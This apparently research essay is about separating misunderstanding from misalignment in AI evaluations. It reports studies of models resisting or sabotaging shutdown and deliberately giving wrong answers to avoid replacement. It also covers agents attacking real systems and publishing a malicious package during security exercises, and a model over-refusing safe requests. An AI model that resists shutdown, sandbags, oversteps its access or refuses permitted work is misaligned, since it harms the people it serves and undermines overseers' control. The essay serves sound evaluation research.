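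The best price to ask for the card is its value, $2. Someone who asks for $3 will miss an offer of $2.50, and someone who asks for $1 may have to accept $1.50. But the prices people named did not match the card's value, and they varied in ways that other researchers have taken as evidence that preferences depend on how a choice is presented. Cason and Plott traced the pattern to a mistake. Some people acted as if they would receive the price they asked for, in which case asking for more than $2 makes sense.

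Testing whether people understand a task can also confirm that a preference is real. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) examined people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. The tendency was still strong among people who had correctly priced an item of known value and could calculate what their choices would earn.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

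Misunderstanding a game is different from having a skill that one cannot describe, and psychologists have studied such skills with simulated machines. In a well-known task from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, a person manages a sugar factory by setting the size of its workforce. The aim is to keep output at 9,000 tons. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P is output in thousands of tons, the rule is

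Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + e,

where e is −1, 0 or 1 at random. The person does not know the rule, and it is hard to guess because output also depends on the previous output. Suppose that the factory last produced 6,000 tons and the manager sets the workforce at 700. Leaving out the random part, output rises to 8,000 tons. If the manager then changes nothing, it falls back to 6,000.

Practice made people better at controlling such systems but did not improve their answers to written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through what they were doing. Many psychologists concluded that people had learned the task unconsciously.

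People who controlled the factory better even tended to do worse on questions about it, but this can happen without unconscious learning. Someone who controls the factory well keeps it near the target and so sees less of how it behaves elsewhere. People who let output vary widely see more of its behaviour, so they do better on a questionnaire about the whole range. Later experiments supported this explanation.

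David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two standards for claims of unconscious learning in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems* (1994). Their information criterion says that a test of what people know must cover the information that drives their performance. Their sensitivity criterion says that the test must be able to detect all of the relevant knowledge, so in practice it should be as sensitive as the measure of performance. If a test falls short of either standard, people may fail it even though they can report the information they used. Shanks and St. John found that most of the evidence for unconscious learning did not meet both standards.

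The factory illustrates the information criterion. A person might run it by remembering particular cases, such as "when output was 6,000, 700 workers brought it close to the target". Asking about the general rule would not reveal this knowledge, so the person would seem to grasp the rule unconsciously when they were really remembering cases consciously.

A later dispute about a card game was mainly about sensitivity. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional large losses, which left the player with a net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two paid only $50 a card but produced a net gain of $250 over ten cards. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, the researchers asked people to say everything they knew about the game and how they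 felt about it.

The ten healthy participants began to favour the good decks before they could say why. They typically reported a hunch at about card 50, and by about card 80 seven could explain which decks were better in the long run. The other three never could, but still chose well. The researchers also measured palm sweat, and found that healthy participants began to sweat more before choosing a bad deck while they still reported no suspicion of it. The researchers concluded that unconscious bodily signals had guided the choices.

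Six patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain showed the reverse pattern, a human counterpart of the knowing-doing gap. Three of them could eventually say which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

People asked to describe a game in their own words may leave out whatever they are unsure of, so their descriptions can understate what they know. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked specific questions instead. They had people rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game. People identified the good decks in their answers more reliably than they chose them in play. When they chose well, their answers nearly always showed enough knowledge to explain the choice.

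Most of the supposed cases of people choosing well without knowledge were therefore what this report calls false failures. The knowledge people reported may not have caused their choices, and detailed questions may have prompted them to work out things they would not otherwise have considered. But this finding removed the main reason to think they had chosen well without that knowledge.

Dienes and Berry (1997) describe the usual finding more modestly. They write that people can learn to keep a system at a set level without being able to freely describe how to make the decisions. That claim still holds if people can answer specific questions about those decisions.

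### What carries over to language models

Both standards proposed by Shanks and St. John apply to comprehension probes for language models. The information criterion requires the probes to ask about the information a particular model used. A probe set can miss that information even if it is sufficient, meaning that the correct answers would determine the right action. If a model cooperates because its partner retaliates, for instance, the relevant question is what the partner would do after a defection. Under the sensitivity criterion, several specific questions are better than one request to explain.

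Andreoni's point about errors in one direction also applies to models. When an uninformed default and a good motive both lead to cooperation, averaging over more games will not distinguish them. The evaluator has to remove the motive, as the economists did. Huynh and colleagues did this by setting the probability of catastrophe to zero, and found that most of their models still contributed. Computer partners are a less reliable control for models than for people, because a model may have no reason to treat a partner described as a computer differently, and many experiments pair models with software anyway. Making contributions useless to everyone, and stating this in the prompt, is safer.

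People correct their misunderstandings through experience in a way that models may not. In the study by Burton-Chellew and Guérin, contributions fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds when players saw their own earnings, but only from 47% to 29% when they saw just what the others had contributed. The players apparently learned from their earnings that contributing did not pay. A language model's network usually does not change during a game, so the model can learn only from the record in its prompt. Fontana and colleagues found that a longer record made Llama2 more cooperative with a partner that never cooperated. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model's confusion will fade by the later rounds.

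People also tend to misunderstand the public goods game in a typical way, which is what makes keystone questions work on them. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's sample, 72% wrongly thought that a selfish player's best contribution always or sometimes depends on what others give, so a single question can identify most of the confused people. Nobody has a comparable list of typical misunderstandings for language models.

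A person who has just answered detailed questions about four decks of cards will return to the game with those questions in mind, so the questions can change the behaviour they are meant to explain. An evaluator can avoid this problem with a model by giving the same game record to separate copies, then asking one for its next move and the others about the rules.

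## When misunderstanding passes for safety or for misalignment

Many safety tests count a run as safe if the model did no harm. An agent that misreads its task can pass such a test by doing nothing relevant, or fail it by causing harm that it did not recognize as harm. An evaluator who looks only at outcomes will then credit the agent with caution or suspect it of harmful motives when it actually misunderstood the task.

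### Harmless because it could not act

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, studied harmlessness in agents that operate a phone. Their benchmark, PhoneSafety, contains 700 risky moments from real phone use in more than 130 apps. At each moment, the agent receives the user's instruction, the recent actions and the current screen, and outputs its next action. In one example, a user wants to download a song and the screen offers a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscription button. An agent that taps an unrelated part of the screen also spends no money, but this does not show it would have asked first.

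Tang and colleagues therefore sorted every action into one of three outcomes: safe, unsafe or nothing useful. If S, U and F are the numbers of each, then

safe-action rate = S / (S + U + F)

conditional safe rate = S / (S + U).

The share of harmless outcomes is (S + F) / (S + U + F), which counts an agent's failures the same as its safe choices. The table compares four of the eight agents on the 684 moments that software could score.

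| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Harmless | Safe-action rate | Conditional safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 396 | 54 | 234 | 92.1% | 57.9% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 130 | 65 | 489 | 90.5% | 19.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 424 | 71 | 189 | 89.6% | 62.0% | 85.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 255 | 168 | 261 | 75.4% | 37.3% | 60.3% |

AutoGLM, a small model, was the second most harmless of the eight agents, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini took the safe action more than three times as often. Most of AutoGLM's harmlessness came from the 489 moments when it did nothing useful.

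The conditional safe rate leaves those moments out, but it can mislead in another way. It ranks AutoGLM above Kimi, although Kimi acted safely about twice as often. AutoGLM's rate is based on only 195 moments, compared with 423 for Kimi, and the moments a weak agent can handle may be the easier ones.

A habit of asking the user could account for much of AutoGLM's conditional score. About 80 of its 130 safe actions came from moments that called for the user's confirmation, where it never took the unsafe action. It also asked the user for help in 31 moments where the answer key required a particular tap. When the user's instruction was harmful, AutoGLM went along with it about twice as often as it refused. On deceptive screens, it did nothing useful in any of the 77 cases.

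An evaluator needs all three counts to see this. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark that gives coding agents harmless twins of its risky tasks, similarly warns that a high conditional safety score need not mean broad competence. It adds that an agent may fail a harmless twin because it refused the task rather than because it couldn't do it.

Refusal can make a capable model look safer than its judgement warrants. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen models on nine existing safety benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no unsafe results on most of them, but it complied with only 32.2% of requests in a benchmark of safe ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that part of its good record comes from refusing too much rather than from understanding which requests are dangerous.

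### Failing to act and failing to understand

Tang and colleagues found that more capable agents tended to take fewer useless actions. Across the eight agents, the score on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with the share of relevant actions, safe or unsafe, but at only 0.239 with the conditional safe rate. Eight agents is a small sample, and the scoring method may explain part of the high correlation, because both the ordinary score and the share of relevant actions depend on tapping the right place.

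Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers removed the screenshot from 200 of the moments and compared five models with and without it. Without the screenshot, the share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average, and the share of safe actions fell from about 52% to 19%. Unsafe actions also fell, from 13.0% to 4.1%. An evaluator who counted only harmful actions would conclude that removing the screenshot made the models safer.

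Still, an agent that takes a useless action might pass a comprehension probe. It may recognize the risk but miss the right button, or answer in a format the software cannot read. It may also choose a sensible action that the answer key leaves out, such as asking the user for confirmation. When Tang and colleagues counted every confirmation request as safe, no agent's safe-action rate rose by more than 4.8 percentage points.

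Instructions also affect how often agents take useless actions. In a further test, a new prompt let agents act without asking again if the user had already authorized the action. Claude Opus 4.6's share of useless actions rose from 38.0% to 51.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 30.0% to 46.5%, though neither model had become less capable. To find out whether an agent misread a screen, an evaluator would have to ask a separate copy of the agent about the screen, such as what a certain button does.

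How dangerous an agent looks also depends on where the risk appears. When the instruction was harmful, GELab-Zero 4B took the unsafe action in 69.8% of cases and the safe one in 0.5%, so it could evidently act on a harmful request. In the other situations, where the agent often has to find the right control on the screen, useless actions made up 66% to 83% of all failures across the agents. Tang and colleagues point out that this kind of harmlessness may disappear once an agent gets better at reading screens.

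### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A harmful or disobedient act can likewise have more than one cause. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, distinguishes agents that do not recognize a constraint from agents that recognize it but do not follow it. These two failures may need different training. Researchers have disagreed about which one explains why some models avoid being switched off.

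The dispute began with experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, in which models worked through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down when they requested the next problem, which would leave the task unfinished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when the prompt included an explicit instruction not to.

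The rates depended heavily on how clear and forceful the instruction was. Models also obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. The prompt asked them to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would keep them from finishing. The team built a similar test, varied the instructions, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

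| Instructions about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

Any next step other than requesting the next problem counted as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in answers early. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. When the shutdown came after the task was finished, Gemini complied every time. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

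Gemini's written reasoning contained further signs of confusion. When it was given the plain instruction to allow a shutdown, its reasoning in 89% of non-compliant runs included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, although it did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

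Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that they too thought the models were mainly trying to complete the task. But they had found that some models still showed the behaviour when instructed that shutdown took precedence. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found it less effective than the wording DeepMind had used. The two groups largely agree about the motive but disagree about how much a perfect result with one wording proves. Even if a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be up to about 0.3%.

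The success of the clearer wording also doesn't show whether the model had misread the priorities or had read them correctly but gave more weight to finishing. A forceful instruction could work in either case, because it both clarifies the priorities and gives the model a stronger reason to comply. An evaluator could test this by asking a separate copy of the model which instruction comes first. If the copy correctly names the shutdown while the original carries on with the maths, confusion becomes a less likely explanation. If the prompt leaves the matter open, the question has no correct answer, and the fault lies with the prompt.

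### Doubts about who is asking

A model may also keep working because it doubts that a request to stop is genuine. This can be sensible, since an attacker might hide a false stop order in a file the agent reads. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into the records of unfinished tasks and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent each request.

On a set of tasks that agents carry out with text commands, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply with 23.0% of requests when it had no way to verify them, but complied with all of them when it could. Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate fell from 47.5% to 11.7% with verification. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did slightly worse, with its rate rising from 6.7% to 8.5%. The version with verification also named the trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check, so these additions may explain part of the improvement.

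If a model doesn't verify stop requests, its obedience could be as misleading as its disobedience. Biyani and colleagues planted 32 false stop requests per model in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed to comply with only 4.0% of genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the false ones, while Claude Fable 5 stopped for one. In a test with only genuine requests, Gemini would look much safer than Claude, but part of the difference may come from Gemini's tendency to obey false requests too.

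When the researchers used recorded sessions with software developers, models failed to comply with 1.4% of requests. Doubt about the sender cannot explain 60.8% of those failures, because they came after the check had confirmed the sender. Some models cited unfinished work instead. However, in 18.5% of the failures whose stated reason the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing a shutdown, which looks more like a mistake about the commands than resistance.

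### Several reasons to resist

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examined a wider range of situations. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own error. The paper defines self-preservation as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. Across fifteen models, 26.4% of 6,944 episodes met this definition, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

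Because the definition does not depend on motives, these rates do not measure how often agents tried to survive for their own sake. Zhang and colleagues studied motives by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. The table gives the share of all episodes in which an agent resisted and cited each reason.

| Change to the scenario | Cited its own fate | Cited the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
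| The agent faces restriction instead of permanent deletion | 3% | 12% |
| The work will get done without the agent | 10% | 6% |

The agents' stated reasons changed as one would expect if they were roughly true, though stated reasons can be false. Fewer agents resisted when deletion was replaced with restriction. This change made the person's request no clearer, so unclear instructions do not explain the drop. DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied even when the prompt included a warning that it would be wiped. The results may differ because DeepMind's prompt gave the shutdown top priority, whereas the person in these scenarios leaves the decision to the agent.

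In one matched pair of scenarios, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. An evaluator using such a test to check comprehension would mistake these deliberate wrong answers for misunderstanding. In another pair, coding agents had to uninstall themselves and delete their memory. They resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agents were responding to a real problem, but they overreacted, because telling the person about the notes would have been enough.

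A lack of ability can also look like self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent cases come from limited ability, such as when an agent ends a conversation too early. In 35% of the episodes with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, which could be stalling or a failure to follow through. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43% of its cases. The researchers counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that deferring can be reasonable.

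When an agent left something out of its work, the judges counted the omission as covert self-preservation only if it concerned the agent's own removal and the agent had done comparable work properly. This rule prevents a generally careless agent from being judged self-interested when its carelessness happens to help it.

### When a misunderstanding is itself a fault

So far, finding a misunderstanding has been a reason to think better of a model that behaved badly. A series of incidents at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, complicates this. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during security exercises. Each exercise was a contest to find a secret held by a fictional target. The prompts stated that the setting was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration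 error had left the internet accessible.

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had followed their instructions under a false belief that the company called arguably reasonable. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of this diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The new assessment found biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and recklessness, in which they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

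In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could have recognized that they were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in only three places, about 1% of its actions.

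This comparison is not quite fair, because the copies were asked directly and the original model had to raise the matter itself. Anthropic therefore also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, this fell to about 15%. The prompt contained the false statement throughout, so that statement alone cannot explain the decline.

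A correct understanding might not have stopped Mythos 5 anyway. Anthropic edited the record just before the model committed to its plan, to strengthen the evidence that the system was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet ended the original plan in every replay, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of them.

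Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic asked at various points whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it had authorization. It seemed to assume that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. Anthropic changed the record to test which of these facts mattered.

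| Added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 went on using the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence of a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

In most of the replays in that 23%, Opus 4.7 only read public pages or user data. Its actions depended on what it understood about permission, so its mistake helps explain what it did. But the mistake was easy to discover. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it did not have permission. Without such prompting, it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

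People draw a similar line. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has made an innocent mistake. It is no longer innocent if the nurse notices that the liquid is the wrong colour, assumes the supplier changed it and gives it anyway, because the nurse then had evidence of the error and the harm was serious enough to require checking.

An evaluator can investigate the same matters in a model by experiment. If fresh copies also misread the evidence, the model probably lacked the ability to read it. If they read it correctly and correcting the original model's mistake changes what it does, the model acted on a belief that it should have checked. If correcting the mistake makes no difference, the belief does not excuse the action, because the model would have acted the same way without it. Whether careless mistakes count as misalignment depends on how one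 defines alignment, but an evaluator would want to know about a model's tendency to make them.

The task may still be partly to blame, because a model that cannot stop has a stronger incentive to believe that continuing is harmless. In the third incident, an internal research model lost access to its target and searched for it on the open internet. When Anthropic replayed the record with an added instruction that let the model end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

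Anthropic's evidence has weaknesses. Other language models did most of the classifying, and Claude's answers changed with the wording of the questions. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what counts as a model holding a belief. The replays avoid part of that disagreement because they compare actions under different evidence, but most began partway through a record that already contained bad behaviour.

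The habit of assuming a simulation may come from training. Many of the environments Claude models train in are simulated, so a model that assumes a simulation whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. Anthropic found a small number of training runs in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, and the websites were fake.

Tests have the same limitation. In 150 simulated versions of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. This result cannot show whether they would have recognized a real system. Anthropic therefore objects to models concluding that harmful actions are acceptable because the setting is simulated, even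 when it is, since models may not be able to tell reliably.

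## Whether such behaviour should count as aligned

People use "aligned" to describe a system's aims, its conduct or both, so two evaluators can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether the word applies. Separating three easily confused verdicts resolves part of this disagreement.

Take the model that cooperates while misstating the payoffs. Its output was acceptable if an informed observer would approve of the move, and the model's confusion cannot change that. The system is aligned if its aims and conduct generally fit what people intend and value, which could be true even if this game reveals nothing about it. The result is evidence of alignment only if an aligned system was more likely to produce it than a misaligned one. In symbols, with B for the behaviour,

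odds of alignment after seeing B = odds before × P(B | aligned) / P(B | misaligned).

Suppose that a default makes a model cooperate in 95% of games whatever its aims. Well-meaning and selfish models are then equally likely to cooperate, so watching more games doesn't change the odds that the model is well-meaning. Now suppose that the model understands a single-round game, in which a player that wants only its own points should defect. If well-meaning models cooperate 90% of the time in this game and selfish ones 30%, one cooperative move triples those odds, so cooperation, though acceptable in both cases, is evidence of alignment only in this one.

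### The argument against counting it

The argument that sensible behaviour on a misunderstood task should not count as aligned has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a system aligned is to say what it is trying to do, or what it would do across a range of situations.
2. A system can try to respect a consideration, such as its partner's score, only if it represents that consideration, meaning that it contains information about it that can affect its actions.
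3. A failed comprehension probe shows that the system did not represent the consideration.
4. Its behaviour is therefore not evidence of alignment.

Some people would object that a system should be judged by its effects, since a customer whose records stay private is equally well protected whatever the agent was trying to do. But its behaviour in untested situations matters too, and past conduct can be a poor guide to that. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values if their documents differed. The objection is strongest where a system's work hardly varies. For example, a program that only plays against a partner that copies its last move needs only a habit of cooperating.

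The link between trying and representing can also be challenged. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of an assistant who buys apples for an employer, believing that the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what the employer wants without representing the preference that matters, and a system can do the same.

The assistant does represent a broader consideration, though, that the employer has wishes worth satisfying. Good intentions combined with a false belief tend to produce the wrong fruit, and would have led the cooperating model to defect if it had acted on the payoffs it stated. The premise still holds in a narrower form: the system must represent either the consideration or a wider aim that covers it, and its action must follow from what it represents.

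The claim about failed probes is the weakest step, because the question may be at fault rather than the model. A dispute about moral reasoning shows how large this effect can be. In the MoReBench benchmark, models write an analysis of an ethical dilemma, and an automated judge checks it against a list of points that philosophers thought a good analysis should contain. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing the list. The table gives the weighted share of the philosophers' points that each model covered.

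| Model | In its analysis | In its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

An evaluator who read only the analyses would have concluded that the models were unaware of considerations they could in fact list. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. RIET Lab, which built a small benchmark on applying moral principles, likewise attributes much of twelve frontier models' low scores to the output format and task framing.

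A model that can list a consideration may not use it. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered more of the philosophers' points in its list than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This suggests the lists measure common knowledge about ethics more than judgement. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a list and organizing an analysis are different abilities.

Models may also overlook a consideration that nobody has pointed out. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that six models did as well as ordinary people or better on published moral scenarios. When the relevant features were hidden among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people at identifying them. These models are now old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model that answers a tidy question well would notice the same facts while working. A failed probe is good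 evidence that a model lacks a representation only if other questions and changes to the situation give the same result.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. Cooperation by default is evidence that the model does not defect by default, and it helps predict what the model will do in similar games. It is not evidence that the model was trying to benefit its partner, just as economists could not count a confused player's contribution as kindness.

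### Conduct, intent and reasons

How much this argument matters depends on what people want the word "aligned" to describe. People who put conduct first want it to describe how a system treats those it affects, and much testing of moral judgement takes this approach in practice. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

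In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between matching people's judgements and validly deriving a judgement from a moral principle and the relevant facts. A model may predict what most people would say about a dilemma without being able to derive that judgement, or it may reason validly from a principle that most people reject. Kierans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to score a model's reasoning and its decision separately.

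Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned AI can still be mistaken, and teaching it more facts would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Some mistakes would still count against its alignment, because an assistant that wanted to help would ask about the operator's wishes when it was unsure and the decision was important. Recklessness of the kind Anthropic found in its security incidents would therefore be evidence against an agent's good intentions.

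Nobody has a precise account of what it means for a program to try. Critics have asked how to distinguish a program that is wrong about a person's wishes from one that is pursuing something else. Christiano accepted that the definition was imprecise, and added that the question of alignment may not be meaningful for very limited systems, such as one that cannot recognize its operator. The same may be true of a model that does not understand a game's payoffs, in which case it would be neither aligned nor misaligned with its partner's interests in that game.

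A much older view is that good conduct earns moral credit only if it is done for the right reasons. In 1785 Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even an inexperienced child, the same fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant held that the shopkeeper's fairness conforms to duty but has no moral worth. It is also fragile, since the shopkeeper would have no reason to stay honest if cheating became safe and profitable.

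The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that an action has moral worth if the person is responding to the features that make it right, whether or not they can state their reasons. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly gives Huck credit because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being.

Haas and colleagues applied a similar distinction to AI in a 2026 *Nature* article that sets out a roadmap for testing moral competence. Moral performance means producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). The two are hard to tell apart because a model can produce text that looks like moral reasoning although the process behind it works differently. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

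They propose to test models by varying many features of a scenario, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should take the party into account and ignore the day. The test does not depend on the model's explanation, so it would work for Huck as well as for a philosopher. May does not believe current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

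Other researchers are more optimistic. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality significantly better than researchers had believed, and Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says the best models are probably better at it than the median person. Neither conclusion settles Haas and colleagues' question of whether the considerations a model can describe also produce its verdicts.

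Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, compared the reasoning that models wrote before giving a verdict on a dilemma with the justification they gave afterwards. The models could generally defend both against critical questions. But every model whose reasoning the researchers could compare used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas. This is only a sign that the stated reason may not be the one that mattered, because a different argument is not necessarily false and another language model classified the arguments.

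Fluent explanations can also mislead evaluators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to perceive a mind behind coherent text, much as they see faces in clouds.

One practical response is to report actions and reasoning side by side, as *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in agents, does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved properly and reasoned fully about the situation in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When several GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved, their reasoning was more often partial than full. In one example, an agent gave efficiency as its reason for continuing to use an old system, without acknowledging that this might be unapproved or deceptive. The action is still bad, but it is weaker evidence of bad intent than if the agent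 had recognized the problem and gone ahead.

### Waiting until the behaviour is reliable

Evaluators could also postpone the label until they know how the behaviour holds up under changed conditions. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argue that a system must have a coherent policy, a consistent way of getting from situations to choices, before anyone can ask whether that policy is the right one. They set four conditions:

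| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stability | Rewording that keeps every morally relevant fact does not change the choice |
| Monotonicity | As one stake rises, the choice may switch but does not go back and forth |
| Decisiveness | The model does not choose almost at random in the same situation |
| Pareto viability | When everyone affected and every authority favour one option, the model chooses it |

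The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. Each job had five wordings and five levels of stakes. No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Rewording a job without changing the stakes shifted how often a model chose an option by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points at least once.

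A fixed default would do well on most of these conditions. A model that always acts is perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive, so it scores S = M = D = 1. To score Pareto viability, the researchers added facts that made one option clearly right, and acting was right in half of these cases. If c is the share of them that a model gets right, then

P = 2c − 1, and the overall score is C = (S × M × D × max(0, P))^(1/4).

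The model that always acts has c = 0.5, so P and C are both 0. Only the clear-cut cases expose its default.

A model can still pass while ignoring something at stake. In a task about responding to a chemical leak, several models made the same choice however much harm the leak threatened, but chose correctly once extra facts settled the matter. Libert and colleagues count this as a legitimate high score because they want to measure consistency without prescribing values. Their test therefore cannot show whether such a model understood the harm but prioritised something else, or never considered the harm.

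Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". They offer two explanations for the models' shifting choices. The models may have an underlying policy that the wording obscures, in which case better training could help. Or they may have no underlying policy, in which case developers would have to rely on restricting what the agents can do.

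That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers designed the main dilemmas so that both options were defensible, and a change of wording may tip a close decision without affecting a clear one. In a job involving questions about a company's privacy policy, GPT-5.4 was unstable on the ambiguous cases but got every clear-cut case right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always disclosed the information in the ambiguous cases but got only about 72% of the clear-cut cases right (P = 0.43). Sometimes it insisted on disclosure even after learning that the documents contained errors.

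Performance also varied greatly between jobs. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the chemical leak and 0.36 on the privacy questions. This variation is a good reason to reserve judgement about a model in general, but an evaluator can still judge its conduct in one well-tested job.

### Whether reasons make behaviour more reliable

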